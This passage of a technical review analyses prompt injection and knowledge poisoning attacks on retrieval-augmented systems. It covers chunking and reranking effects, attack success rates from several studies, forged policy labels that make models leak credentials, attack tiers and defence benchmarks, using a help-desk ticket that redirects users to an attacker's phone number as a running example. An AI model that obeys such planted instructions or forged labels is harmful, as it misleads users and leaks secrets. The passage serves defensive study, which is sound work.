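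In a store of two million Wikipedia documents, 40 or 60 planted ones were enough to put at least one in the top five for 72% to 74% of unseen questions. The earlier attacks did so for at most 6%, although Chen and colleagues had to adapt them to a new objective, which may have weakened them. The answer then promoted the attacker's chosen product or method in 26% to 31% of all cases. Most of the test questions were machine-written. On a smaller set of real user questions, about 77 per topic, retrieval fell to between 59% and 61%, and promotion to between 24% and 26%. In an equally large store of medical abstracts, where many legitimate documents compete on health topics, retrieval was about 50%.

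Forty documents are a tiny share of two million, but one person would struggle to add that many to a company's ticket queue unnoticed. The method suits an attacker who can publish freely on sites that many systems index. It is also a form of knowledge poisoning, since the documents contain false claims but no instructions for the model. Adding an instruction to each document would change its vector and could weaken the links between the documents. Chen and colleagues do not report testing this. They list one earlier method, UniC-RAG, that includes instructions and covers a large set of questions, but the attacker has to know those questions in advance.

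## What chunking and reranking do to injected text

Chunking can disable an attack by accident, even when the planted document matches the question well. A chunk boundary may split the instruction, so that no chunk contains all of it. A boundary may also separate the instruction from the text that resembles the question, and the retriever may then return the chunk with that text but not the one with the instruction.

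### Where the cuts fall

Suppose the outsider's help-desk ticket is 600 tokens long. The VPN complaint occupies tokens 1 to 150, the instruction occupies tokens 241 to 280, and the rest is small talk. Three chunker settings treat this ticket differently:

| Chunk size and overlap | First chunk | Second chunk |
|---|---|---|
| 256 tokens, no overlap | Tokens 1–256: the complaint and the first 16 tokens of the instruction | Tokens 257–512: the last 24 tokens of the instruction |
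| 256 tokens, overlap of 64 | Tokens 1–256: the complaint and the first 16 tokens of the instruction | Tokens 193–448: the whole instruction, without the complaint |
| 512 tokens, no overlap | Tokens 1–512: the complaint and the whole instruction | Tokens 513–600: small talk |

With 512-token chunks, the ticket works as the outsider intended. With 256-token chunks and no overlap, the instruction is split across two chunks, so the model would need both and would have to join the parts itself, as it does when an attacker splits an instruction on purpose. The 64-token overlap keeps the instruction whole, but the chunk that contains it no longer includes the VPN complaint and has to rank in the top-k without it.

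The chance of a cut is easy to calculate. Let an instruction of $L$ tokens start at a random point in a long document, and let the chunks have $c$ tokens with an overlap of $o$. If $L$ is no larger than $c$, the chance that no chunk contains the whole instruction is

$$P(\text{cut})=\frac{\max(0,\;L-1-o)}{c-o}$$

Without overlap, 256-token chunks would cut a 40-token instruction about 15% of the time and 512-token chunks about 8% of the time. With an overlap of at least 39 tokens, some chunk always contains the whole instruction. Chen and colleagues report that Microsoft recommends 512-token chunks with a 25% overlap for Azure AI Search, and that the LlamaIndex toolkit defaults to 1,024-token chunks with a 200-token overlap. Either setting would keep a one-sentence instruction whole. A short instruction is therefore more likely to be separated from the on-topic text around it than to be cut.

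Pasquini, Strohmeier and Troncoso (2024), in *Neural Exec*, treated this kind of processing as an obstacle that an attacker could plan for. They divided an injection into a "payload", the command itself, and an "execution trigger", the text that gets the model to treat the command as an instruction. The handwritten triggers of the time typically began with line breaks and rows of separator characters. Chunkers often cut at line breaks, so they would tend to separate such an injection from the on-topic text before it. A payload that worked when pasted directly into a prompt might therefore never reach the prompt through retrieval. Pasquini and colleagues reported that, with full access to the target model, an optimizer could find triggers that persist through chunking and retrieval.

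### Attacks tuned to whole documents

Nie and colleagues measured how much less often three existing knowledge poisoning attacks succeed when a retrieval system adds chunking and a reranker. An attack succeeds when the model gives the attacker's false answer. The baseline system indexed whole documents and passed the retriever's results straight to the model. The table gives the range of success rates across six language models on Natural Questions.

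| Attack | Retriever only | With chunking and reranking |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 86–93% | 12–15% |
| RAG Paradox | 90–94% | 14–24% |
| Joint-GCG | 90–96% | 28–33% |
| Nie and colleagues' own attack | 91–96% | 92–96% |

The three older attacks did about as badly on HotpotQA and MS MARCO, succeeding 15% to 37% of the time in the fuller pipeline.

PoisonedRAG shows how a cut could do this. It puts the expected question into the planted text to help with retrieval, and a boundary can leave the question in one chunk and the false answer in the next. Nie and colleagues measure the damage with a ratio they call the signal retention rate. For a question $q$ and a planted document $D$, it compares the best-matching chunk with the whole document:

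$$\text{SRR}=\frac{\max_{c\in D}\,\text{sim}(q,c)}{\text{sim}(q,D)}$$

With their smallest chunks, the median was between 0.30 and 0.34 for the older attacks and 0.81 for their own. They estimate that a chunk needs about 0.70 to get through reranking reliably. With chunks four times as large, the median for the older attacks rose to around 0.7.

Their chunks are very small, though, at 128, 256 and 512 characters, not tokens. A 128-character chunk holds only about 20 English words. At roughly four characters per token, even the largest chunk has about 130 tokens, a quarter of what Azure recommends. The losses may be much smaller in a system with ordinary settings.

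In Nie and colleagues' own attack, each passage makes sense on its own, covers the subject of the question and gives the false answer. During optimization, the attacker also tests the text against shifted chunk boundaries and a stand-in reranker. In the main setting, the attacker has open models from the same architecture family as the target's but does not know its exact chunk settings. The result stays above 88% on all three datasets.

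It is unclear which part of the design matters most, because the paper's table and text conflict. In the table, success with GPT-4o falls from 92% to 56% without the reranker component, to 61% without the boundary component, and to 43% without the component that keeps each passage coherent. The text gives the reranker drop as the largest and puts the coherence drop at 19 points, where the table implies 49. In both, success is only 14% when the attack is optimized for retrieval alone.

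### Early and late chunking

Systems usually cut a document into chunks first and then embed each chunk separately, which Nie and colleagues call early chunking. In late chunking, the embedding model reads the whole document and produces a vector for every token. The system then divides the token vectors into chunks and averages those in each chunk. The text of each chunk is the same under either method, but a late chunk's vector also reflects the rest of the document. For example, the vector for a late chunk that says "click the second option" can reflect the VPN instructions around it.

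Nie and colleagues tested their own attack under both methods, using three retrievers, two rerankers and six language models. These are the approximate ranges of its success rates across all of those combinations and the three datasets:

| Chunk size | Early chunking | Late chunking |
|---|---|---|
| 128 characters | 80–86% | 70–77% |
| 256 characters | 80–89% | 80–86% |
| 512 characters | 88–94% | 87–94% |

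Late chunking weakens the attack by about 10 points at the smallest chunk size and by almost nothing at the largest. Nie and colleagues attribute the gap to dilution: the attacker tuned each passage to match the question by itself, and the surrounding document pulls the passage's vector away from that match. Larger chunks already contain more of the surrounding text, so the two methods produce more similar vectors.

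This evidence doesn't justify choosing late chunking as a defense. Nie and colleagues report the comparison only for their chunk-aware attack, in which every passage already matches the query well and late chunking can weaken that match. Late chunking could even help the attack in the help-desk ticket. With 256-token chunks and a 64-token overlap, the chunk with the instruction lacks the VPN complaint, but late chunking would give its vector some of the complaint's meaning and might raise its rank.

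### Unknown chunk sizes and reworded questions

An outsider usually can't find out how a company splits its documents into chunks. In *Confundo*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who knows nothing about the target system and cannot query it. They trained a small language model to write short texts that change the answer to a chosen question, and placed each text inside a longer document. During training, they cut these texts at random points and rewarded the model when at least one part still worked. They also rewarded it for texts that worked for several wordings of the question.

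The target system used 128-token chunks, the size that gave the best accuracy on ordinary questions, and passed the top three to the model. On questions about the Harry Potter books, the attack made Llama 3 8B give the attacker's chosen wrong answer 88% of the time. AuthChain, the strongest of four earlier attacks, succeeded 54% of the time.

Length probably accounts for some of this difference. The new texts averaged 31 words and AuthChain's averaged 115. At Hu and colleagues' ratio of words to tokens, 115 words is about 143 tokens, so an average AuthChain text could not fit in a 128-token chunk. By the formula above, a 40-token text has a 30% chance of being split at that chunk size, assuming no overlap.

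Larger chunks made some of the earlier attacks more effective but the new one slightly less effective. The new attack's text was short, so it made up a smaller share of each chunk as the chunks grew.

Hu and colleagues also trained a version without the components meant for pipeline conditions. The system still retrieved this version's text for 91% of questions, down from 100%, but the success rate fell from 88% to 59% with Llama 3 and 62% with Qwen3, so a retrieved text changed the answer only about two-thirds of the time. Most of the loss came after retrieval, possibly because the retriever often returned a piece that matched the question but lacked the false answer.

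The fully trained attack lost 7 percentage points when the question was reworded, while the earlier attacks lost a further 40–50%. A tester who uses only the attacker's exact question would therefore overstate the danger of those earlier attacks. However, Chang and colleagues' optimized triggers mostly still worked after rewording, so how much rewording weakens planted text depends on the attack.

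### Rerankers can promote injected text

The main comparison by Nie and colleagues introduces chunking and reranking at the same time, so it doesn't measure how much damage each does. Yin and colleagues restored the pipeline stages one at a time in their product-search tests, which involved no chunking.

The test began with a fixed set of ten retrieved listings, with the attacked one in last place. When a reranker reordered the ten before the model read them, the average success rate of the seven attacks rose by 16.5 percentage points. Passing on only the top five then lowered it by 4.6 points. Some of the initial increase may be unrelated to the injections, since a listing in last place can only move up.

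Another test avoids this problem by attacking listings that the reranker had placed tenth. The instruction override attack moved them to about fourth place on average. Because the reranker was a general-purpose language model, it could follow the planted instruction too.

Three attacks that used the model's gradients to choose their tokens left those listings around ninth place. Even with retrieval guaranteed, their listings reached the top five at most 8% of the time. Yin and colleagues point out that these attacks were tuned to change the final answer, not the ranking.

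They then put the edited listings back into the index and ran the retriever again. On average, 79.9% of the listings that had ranked tenth stayed on the shortlist. Only 59% stayed with instruction override, whose fixed command diluted the product description with unrelated text. Between 88% and 95% stayed with CORE-Reason and two other attacks that use a language model to rewrite their text. Through the whole pipeline, averaged over keyword and vector retrieval, those three attacks succeeded 40% to 54% of the time, compared with 2% or less for the gradient attacks.

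Listing order also matters. Except in the gradient attacks, the reranker tended to promote attacked listings that came late in its input, while the answering model more often recommended those that came early. The reranker can therefore move an attacked listing from near the bottom of the shortlist to a position where the answering model is more likely to recommend it.

A specialized reranker, trained to score relevance, gives an attacker less opportunity to issue commands, but it may still rank planted text highly. Hu and colleagues used one, and their attack still succeeded 78% of the time. They say the reranker had a limited effect because the order of the retrieved chunks made little difference to the answer, which suggests that it reordered chunks without discarding many. Chen and colleagues kept only the best five of 50 candidates, and the success rate of their topic-wide attack fell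 by only 2.8 to 4.8 points. In both studies the planted texts read like direct answers to the user's question, and there is no obvious reason why being false would lower their relevance scores.

### When chunking changes almost nothing

Chen and colleagues repeated their attack after splitting the planted documents with Azure's recommended settings of 512 tokens and a 128-token overlap. In stores of 500,000 to two million documents, the success rate rose by 0.02 to 0.36 percentage points. Chunk size explains much of the difference between this result and the collapse that Nie and colleagues found. Nie and colleagues used 512 characters rather than 512 tokens, so the chunks in Chen's test were about four times as large.

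The planted documents were also short for chunks of that size. The few broad ones had about 430 to 500 tokens and fit into a single chunk. The more specific ones had about 580 to 650. A 650-token document would be split into two chunks, with tokens 1 to 512 in the first and 385 to 650 in the second, so little context is lost at the boundary.

The attack's design also helps, because each document argues for the same product or method throughout and names it repeatedly, so either chunk can promote it. Splitting also gives the retriever two entries instead of one, and a chunk that covers part of the subject may match a question better than the full document does. That could be why the share of questions for which the system retrieved planted text rose slightly, by 0.30 to 1.13 percentage points. Chen and colleagues' result agrees with what Nie and colleagues found for their chunk-aware attack,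 in that texts that make their point in every passage lose little of their effect when a chunker separates the passages.

It is uncertain how far this applies to injected instructions. Nie, Hu, Chen and their colleagues planted false claims, and Yin and colleagues planted instructions in listings that they did not split into chunks. Splitting could harm an injected instruction more than an argument, because half an instruction is usually less useful to an attacker than half an argument. But an instruction can also be much shorter, and a modest overlap between chunks keeps a single sentence whole every time.

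Smaller chunks with no overlap would split injected instructions more often, but they would also split legitimate procedures and policies. Ordinary chunking can hinder long planted texts and those whose instruction sits far from the material that matches the question. It offers little protection against a complete instruction in a short, relevant passage, so operators shouldn't count it as a defense. They should still run their security tests through the chunker and reranker they use, since these can weaken one attack and promote another.

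## What counts as an injected instruction and why models follow it

Once a planted passage is in the prompt, it can change the answer by giving the model an instruction, as in indirect prompt injection, or false information, as in knowledge poisoning. The difference matters to a defender because a model that never followed instructions in documents would still repeat a wrong phone number it found in one.

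### Task or belief

The model's output can't separate the two. Wang, Jia and Gong (2025), in *ObliInjection*, define a successful prompt injection as follows. The user's task consists of an instruction $s_t$ and some data, which the attacker alters to produce $x_c$. The attack succeeds if the model $f$, given both joined end to end, returns a response equivalent to the attacker's chosen response $r_e$:

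$$f(s_t\parallel x_c)\simeq r_e$$

A false claim can meet this condition as easily as a command. Wang, Jia and Gong count the *PoisonedRAG* attack (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) as a prompt injection, although its planted texts contain no instructions. But Mu and colleagues list poisoning and injection as separate threats.

A more useful test is whether the text changes the model's task or changes the information it relies on to do the user's task. One way to apply it is to imagine a clerk who answers from the same passages but treats them only as evidence and never follows instructions in them. The text is knowledge poisoning if she would still give the attacker's answer, and an injection if only a reader who obeyed the text would give it. A help-desk ticket that gives a new phone number for the IT department could fool the clerk. A ticket that instructs the assistant to send everyone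 with login trouble to some number would not, because it doesn't state whose number it is.

### PoisonedRAG, the standard poisoning case

The attacker in PoisonedRAG picks a question and a wrong answer to it. In one example, the question is who runs OpenAI, the chosen answer is Tim Cook, and the planted text is a few sentences of invented news about his appointment. Zou and colleagues require that the retriever rank such a text in the top-k and that the model give the wrong answer when it reads this text alone.

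Planting five texts per question in a store of 2.7 million passages made PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, give the wrong answer to 97% of 100 questions from Natural Questions. When the planted texts contained only the question, with no claim attached, they were always retrieved, but the attack succeeded only 3% of the time.

The system retrieved five passages per question, so the five planted ones took up nearly all the places. Wang, Jia and Gong point out that success drops sharply when planted passages are a minority. A follow-up, *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), limits the attacker to one text per question and reports better results than earlier attacks.

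Zou and colleagues also planted plain commands to give the wrong answer. On Natural Questions, these succeeded only 62% of the time, but the retriever also retrieved fewer of them (73%, against 96% of the false claims). On HotpotQA, where it retrieved nearly all of both, commands succeeded 93% of the time and false claims 99%.

*MIRAGE* (Chen, He et al., 2026) repeated the comparison under harder conditions, with one planted document competing against long legitimate ones. It ran 1,000 trials per document collection on GPT-4o mini. On questions about recent events, the retriever found both kinds of text at least 98% of the time, but false claims succeeded in 54% of trials and commands in 27%. The rates were 56% and 39% on biomedical papers, and 89% and 80% on financial reports. These rates apparently cover only the trials in which the retriever found the planted document, since some rates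 in the same table are higher than the retrieval rate. Most of the gap therefore comes from how the model treated the text. The result shows that a model can resist many planted commands and still accept false claims. It doesn't show that false claims are more effective in general, because the test used only one small model from 2024 and one basic command.

### Cases that are hard to classify

*Rag 'n Roll* (De Stefano, Schönherr and Pellegrino, 2024) describes an email that claims to come from one of the user's contacts and announces a new address. When the user later asks for the contact's address, the assistant gives the attacker's. The paper presents this as an indirect prompt manipulation, but the clerk would make the same mistake, so by the test above it is knowledge poisoning.

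A passage that says only "the answer is yes" is harder to classify. Under a heading that repeats the user's question, it is an unsupported claim that a reader might believe. Without the heading, it makes no usable claim, so a model that answers "yes" to whatever the user asks has treated it as an instruction. A tester can check by asking about something unrelated, since a false claim about VPN access shouldn't change an answer about parking. If the answer does change, the passage is working as an instruction. An unchanged answer doesn't rule this out, because the passage could be an instruction aimed at one question, like the commands that Zou and colleagues planted.

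An imperative sentence isn't necessarily an injected instruction either. A VPN manual contains imperatives for the employee to follow, such as opening a menu, choosing an option and entering a code, and the assistant does its job by repeating them. A filter that removed every imperative would remove much of what the help desk needs.

Whether planted text counts as poisoning or injection depends on the system as well as the text. If an attacker adds a step to the manual that tells the reader to call his number, an assistant that only writes answers would pass the step on as part of the procedure, which is poisoning. An agent that can place calls might make the call itself, which makes the same sentence an injection. The EchoLeak email was an injection of this kind. It read like a request to its human recipient, but Copilot acted on it.

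The test is inconclusive when a user tells an agent to follow the setup guide in the wiki, because that request makes every step in the guide part of the task, including any that an attacker has added. To separate a malicious step from the others, the agent would have to know which steps the user would have agreed to.

### Labels that pose as policy

Suppose a shared wiki page contains a database password, and the developer has told the assistant never to repeat passwords. Someone adds a line saying that the page's contents are approved for exact quotation. The line is a false claim about what the assistant may do, not an order. But the developer's rules are part of the task, so text that changes how the model applies them is better classed as an injection.

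In the single-author preprint *Document-Authored Control-Signal Impersonation* (June 2026), Zhu studies this kind of text and also classes it as indirect prompt injection. The forged text can imitate metadata, a record of where a document came from, a claim of authority or a disclosure policy. It is a disguised injection, a category that also covers complete instructions hidden from human readers.

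In Zhu's experiments, the prompt contained a rule against revealing exact credentials, a document with a fake credential, and a user request that called for the line containing the credential. Zhu ran 200 trials per condition and counted a leak whenever the answer reproduced all or part of the credential. The table gives average leak rates for forged labels and for ordinary commands to override the rule or reveal the credential.

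| Model | Forged labels | Commands |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 20.5% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.3% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 87.5% | 85.1% |
| GLM-4.7 | 96.7% | 72.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Low | 5.0% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.2% | 0.1% |

The highest leak rates are weak evidence of the attack's effect, because some of these models often leaked without one. DeepSeek V4 Flash leaked without an attack in about 60% of trials, and Qwen3.5 did in 68% in a related test. DeepSeek V4 Pro gives the clearest evidence because it leaked in this test only after Zhu added an attack. Under attack, it commonly leaked when the user pressed for an exact copy, but it often gave a safe answer when asked for a summary.

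The leak rate also depended on the label's meaning. On Qwen3.5, a label permitting disclosure raised the rate from 68% to 91.5%, and one claiming an administrator's authority raised it to 85.5%. A nonsense label (69%) and a label forbidding quotation (67%) made almost no difference. Forged labels were also harder to detect than commands. A detector based on DeepSeek flagged 2% of the labels and 73% of the commands, while one based on Gemini flagged 68% of the labels and 100% of the commands.

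Zhu then tested whether the labels still had an effect after retrieval. In a pipeline modeled on LangChain, a common RAG toolkit, two kinds of label raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's leak rate from 1.5% to 34% and 41.5%. With keyword search over paragraph-sized chunks, the rate never exceeded 3%, probably because chunking separated the label from the credential. The Gemini results are hard to interpret because the same two labels caused no leaks in one run of the LangChain-style pipeline but caused leaks in 29% and 22.5% of trials in a rerun.

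The proposed fix is to keep the application's own labels apart from document text, and to state in the prompt that any label or policy inside a document is data and can't change the rules. On DeepSeek V4 Pro, this reduced leaks from 19% to 0.2% for forged labels and from 31.6% to 0.1% for commands. The fix worked less well on weaker models. In a test with combined keyword and vector search, DeepSeek V4 Flash still leaked 75.5% of the time and GLM-4.7 91.5%. A generic warning about untrusted text raised Qwen3.5's average leak rate from 85.4% to 93.5%. Replacing the credential with a placeholder before it enters the prompt stopped every leak on the two models that Zhu tested, since the model then has no credential to copy.

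The leak rates apply only to a narrow scenario. The forged label has to sit near a secret that somebody else wrote, as could happen in a shared page or comment thread. The model then returns the leaked value to the user who asked for it, so an outside attacker would still need a way to obtain it.

### Why models follow retrieved text

Developers train models to follow the instructions in their prompts. Wang, Jia and Gong attribute prompt injection to this ability and to the lack of separation between instructions and data, but they state this as a premise and don't test it. Chang and colleagues found that instruction-trained versions of models tended to be easier to hijack. This supports the idea, but such training can also change a model in other ways.

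Zhu's comparison of prompt layouts partly shows how much the missing boundary between instructions and documents contributes. On DeepSeek V4 Pro, the average leak rate under attack was 20.7% with the original layout, 13.2% with a generic warning and 4% with markers around the untrusted text. It was 0.2% or less with two layouts that kept trusted instructions and documents in separate sections. The attack text was the same each time, so the way the prompt was presented must account for much of the difference on this model.

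But these layouts are text in the same prompt, and the model can disregard them. When Wang, Jia and Gong labeled the start of each product review, their attack still succeeded 96.3% of the time. However, their labels only numbered the reviews, while Zhu's layouts included rules about what a document may not do. Wang, Jia and Gong also optimized their attack text, which Zhu did not.

Another explanation is that a model obeys text that appears to have authority. Zhu tested this by placing the same claim of authority in different parts of the prompt:

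| Where the claim appeared | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro Low |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0% | 0% |
| System text | 15% | 87% |
| Document metadata | 25% | 0% |
| Quoted text in the document | 0% | 0% |

Gemini acted on the claim only when it came from the system, which is how a model should behave. DeepSeek also acted on it when it appeared in document metadata, but not when the document quoted it. Zhu describes these results as evidence that the apparent source matters, not as proof of what happens inside the model.

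Two of Zhu's results fit the explanation poorly. First, if DeepSeek had mistaken the document's label for a real one, the real label should have caused at least as many leaks, but it caused fewer (15% against 25%). Second, in the comparison with commands, a simple permission to quote, without official-looking wording, raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's leak rate by 17.5 percentage points, nearly as much as the forged labels did (20.5). On DeepSeek V4 Flash, it raised the rate by more than the labels did (36 points against 29.8). The model may respond to permission placed close to the secret, whether or not it looks official. That is conjecture, but it fits the numbers at least as well as the original explanation.

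The false claims of authority in Unit 42's web data show what attackers expect to work, not what does.

### One source among many

A model's response may also depend on where the planted text falls in the prompt and how much other text surrounds it. Wang, Jia and Gong (NDSS 2026) studied an attacker who controls one source among many and doesn't know the developer's instruction, what the other sources contain or the order in which the system will arrange them.

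They define the attack success rate as an average over random orders. If $X$ is the set of legitimate texts, $x$ the attacker's text and $\pi$ a random ordering, then

$$\text{ASR}=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\mathbf{1}\{f(s_t\parallel\pi(X\cup\{x\}))\simeq r_e\}\right]$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 when the attack succeeds and 0 otherwise. They estimated it from 50 orders per task. The attacker's goal was to replace the answer with a short fixed sentence, such as a claim that a product is useless.

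ObliInjection surrounds a command with text that an optimizer has tuned across many random orderings of the sources, using invented stand-ins for the other sources. The table gives average success rates over seven open models. "Combined Attack" is a handwritten injection designed for the end of a prompt. Two rows show ObliInjection with one component replaced.

| Attack | One of 100 reviews | One of 6 news articles | One of 10 passages |
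|---|---|---|---|
| Combined Attack | 5.9% | 22.2% | 26.9% |
| Neural Exec | 7.1% | 36.5% | 20.5% |
| JudgeDeceiver | 56.8% | 40.1% | 48.5% |
| ObliInjection, older optimizer | 28.0% | 61.5% | 55.7% |
| ObliInjection, tuned on one fixed order | 90.8% | 85.3% | 91.0% |
| ObliInjection | 99.0% | 98.7% | 99.6% |

Wang, Jia and Gong blame the earlier attacks' poor results mainly on the unknown order. They argue that a handwritten injection that lands in the middle is much less effective because legitimate text follows it. Their table suggests that order matters less than the optimizer, at least for optimized attacks. ObliInjection did only 8 to 13 percentage points worse when tuned on a single order, but 37 to 71 points worse with the older optimizer.

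Averages over random orders also can't show which positions are weak. A direct test would move one fixed text through the prompt and record the success rate at each position. In Yin and colleagues' product search, early listings did better with the answering model, so the end of the prompt is evidently not the best position for every attack.

The attack transferred unevenly to closed models. Text tuned on five open models succeeded 24% of the time against GPT-4o. GPT-4o's interface returned token probabilities, which give an attacker useful feedback. After about 120,000 queries that used them, the rate rose to 95.2%, and the resulting text also worked 87.3% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

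All of these trials put the planted text straight into the prompt. In a full pipeline, retrieval and reranking could be a serious obstacle, as they were for Yin and colleagues' gradient-tuned listings. An attacker whose text is sure to be included, such as a reviewer on a site that summarizes every review, wouldn't face that obstacle.

More legitimate text may weaken simpler attacks. Chen, He and colleagues raised the number of documents retrieved from the biomedical collection from 5 to 20. In trials where the planted document was retrieved, the success rate fell from 39% to 31% for commands and from 56% to 43% for false claims. Dilution may not explain the whole drop, because retrieving more documents also brings in planted ones that match the question less well. Commands were also retrieved more often, in 86% of trials instead of 60%. Multiplying the two rates shows that their end-to-end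 success rose slightly, from about 23% to 27%, so retrieving more documents did not protect against them.

The content of the added documents probably matters more than their number. De Stefano and colleagues found that most attacks on complete RAG systems succeeded about 40% of the time, or up to 60% when they also counted answers that gave both the true and the false information. Changing the system's settings helped little, and the most protective combination severely damaged its normal function. Attacks became less effective when the store held redundant copies of the correct information.

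## Attack tiers: what they rank and how they compare

Attack tiers rank classes of attacks by sophistication or by the attacker's access. Testers who sort their attacks into tiers can show which kinds they covered and which they left out. A claim that a defense blocks 95% of injections means little unless the testers say which injections they tried. For example, a defense that removes bare commands from retrieved text may miss an instruction that looks like a policy notice, and it may fail against an attacker who rewrites the text after every refusal.

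### From a plain command to a split one

The table orders five kinds of injection roughly by how much the attacker has to do. The last column shows which factor of the end-to-end success rate each one raises: "retrieved", "intact" (the complete instruction reaches the prompt) or "followed".

| Tier | What the attacker adds | Access and effort | Factor it raises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain injection | Nothing beyond a complete, visible instruction | Write access to the store and a few minutes | None (the baseline) |
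| Disguised injection | Concealment from human readers, or the look of metadata or policy | Write access and some knowledge of the parser or of official labels | Posing as policy can raise "followed"; concealment raises none of the three but helps the text get past human reviewers |
| Retrieval-optimized injection | Text that resembles the expected questions | Write access and a guess at the questions; fine tuning also takes requests to an embedding model | "Retrieved" |
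| Adaptive attack | Revisions based on how the target or its defense responds | A way to test against the target or a copy of it, often many times | Whichever factor the feedback reflects |
| Fragmented injection | A division of the instruction into pieces, none of which states it in full | Room to plant several pieces that will reach the prompt together | "Intact", but only where a filter would have removed the whole instruction |

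The outsider's help-desk ticket, which openly tells the assistant to send employees to his phone number, is a plain injection. It would be a disguised injection if he put the sentence in white text or presented it as an IT department rule, and a retrieval-optimized one if he added wording that matches questions about VPN passwords. Chang and colleagues showed with their triggers that such wording can be cheap to produce. For an adaptive attack, he would also need to see how the system responds, perhaps through a public chatbot that uses the same store.

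Splitting an instruction across chunks can help an attacker when a filter inspects each chunk separately, even though all the pieces have to reach the prompt and the model has to join them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the retriever returns some of the planted text 60% of the time, whether the instruction is whole or split. In half of those cases, all the pieces of a split instruction arrive together. The model follows a whole instruction 80% of the time and a split one 40% of the time. The filter stops 90% of whole instructions but only 10% of split ones.

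| | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Whole instruction | 0.60 × 1.00 × 0.80 = 48% | 0.60 × 0.10 × 0.80 = 4.8% |
| Split instruction | 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 = 12% | 0.60 × 0.45 × 0.40 = 10.8% |

The split attack succeeds a quarter as often as the whole one without the filter, but more than twice as often with it. Any ranking of the tiers by danger therefore has to specify which defense is in place.

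### How published schemes differ

No published scheme appears to use this order or to put fragmentation across chunks at the top. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Ramakrishnan and Balaji, 2025) comes fairly close with three levels. Level 1 uses familiar phrases to override instructions, and Level 2 obscures the attack or blends it into legitimate content. At Level 3, the model has to combine hostile content over several reasoning steps, but that content doesn't have to be in different chunks. RAGShield, a defense that screens documents, comes with six tiers ordered by the attacker's access.

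Other schemes categorize or break down attacks without ranking them. The survey *Agentic AI Security* (2025) lists "payload splitting" as one type among several and notes that it exploits systems that combine multiple documents. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) breaks each attack into components, such as delivery and payload. For knowledge poisoning, *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) separates the attacker's objective, knowledge and limit on planted documents.

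In *PIAtlas*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) compared the categories of 44 earlier taxonomies, standards and labeling schemes and found that they rest on incompatible principles. Their own scheme classifies attacks only by how the injected text is constructed, not by how it reaches the model, what the attacker wants or how the attacker found the wording. This would split the disguised tier, because posing as policy concerns how text is constructed and hiding text concerns how it is delivered. It would also eliminate the adaptive tier, which is defined by how the attacker searches for wording.

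### Four dimensions

The five tiers combine four choices the attacker makes: how the text looks, whether to tune it to rank well, whether to revise it using feedback, and whether to split the instruction into several pieces. If each choice is a yes or no, there are $2^4=16$ possible combinations. In a plain injection all four are no, and in each higher tier only one is yes, which leaves 11 combinations without a tier.

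*Divide and Inject* (2026) reports that fragments placed in separate tool outputs and refined through adaptive search succeeded 40.7% or 47.6% of the time, depending on the amount of filler text. Fragmented injections without adaptive search have tended to do poorly. A tester who tried only those could report a low success rate for the "highest" tier and wrongly conclude that the defense was strong.

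Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, classify attacks along nine dimensions with two categories each, which gives 512 combinations. Fragmentation is one of the nine and has no special rank. They warn against reading the categories as a scale of difficulty, because a person looking at a page may miss an instruction in an HTML comment, while a detector that reads the page's code may catch it.

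Of the 144 pairings of two categories from different dimensions, 19 (13%) did not appear in any of the nine benchmarks checked. Of the 36 pairings that involved only the less common categories, such as fragmented and hidden, 15 did not appear in any of them.

They then took 40 attack cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark for tool-using agents, all of which had failed against GPT-5.6-Luna. They had a model rewrite each case so that the injection concerned the user's own topic, took effect only under a stated condition, and changed the content of an action without changing which action the agent took. Seven of the 40 rewritten attacks succeeded without a defense, and eight succeeded against MELON, a defense that compares the agent's behavior under the real task and a masked one. None of the three properties matches a tier in the table above. The rewriting could also alter the user's request, so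 the injected text may not account for the whole difference. Still, testing only the original 40 cases would have given a false impression of safety. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues ask developers of defenses to name the categories they tested instead of claiming protection against prompt injection in general.

### The 847-case benchmark

Ramakrishnan and Balaji built 847 test cases by varying the wording and obfuscation of 200 templates. Each case pairs a user's query with hostile retrieved text. They ran the cases on seven models from 2023, including GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B, and added three defenses one at a time. The first filters passages by comparing them with known attacks and harmless text. The second marks the retrieved text in the prompt and tells the model that this text has no authority. The third checks the finished answer. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

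| Defenses in place | Direct injection | Context manipulation | Instruction override | Data exfiltration | Cross-context contamination | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7 | 68.4 | 71.0 | 79.6 | 62.3 | 73.2 |
| Filter | 41.2 | 38.6 | 43.7 | 36.9 | 44.8 | 41.0 |
| Filter and prompt rules | 22.8 | 19.4 | 25.1 | 21.5 | 28.3 | 23.4 |
| All three | 7.3 | 9.2 | 10.8 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 8.7 |

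Context manipulation changes how the model interprets its role without an explicit command. Instruction override redefines the model's main task. Cross-context contamination is meant to have effects that persist over several rounds of retrieval. Data exfiltration is a goal rather than a form of attack, so the five categories overlap. For example, an attacker could try to steal data with a direct command or with subtle framing.

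Without a defense, direct injection was the most successful of the five attack categories and cross-context contamination was the least. The filter cut direct injection's success rate by about half but cross-context contamination's by only 28%, which left cross-context contamination with the highest rate of the five. A defender who already had the filter would have focused on the wrong attacks by relying on the undefended ranking.

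The filter reduced successes by 78% at sophistication Level 1 and 42% at Level 3, as one might expect, but by only 44% overall. It must have done worse on Level 2 than on Level 3, unless Level 1 accounted for less than about 6% of successes without defenses. The prompt rules worked about equally well at every level, reducing successes by 62% to 67%. Most attacks that got past all three defenses were at Level 3.

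The full defense kept 94.3% of the models' ordinary task performance and wrongly flagged 5.7% of harmless contexts. But the 8.7% rate was measured only on attacks fixed in advance, against models that are now about three years old. Ramakrishnan and Balaji acknowledge that an attacker could adapt to the defenses.

### Hidden text on web pages

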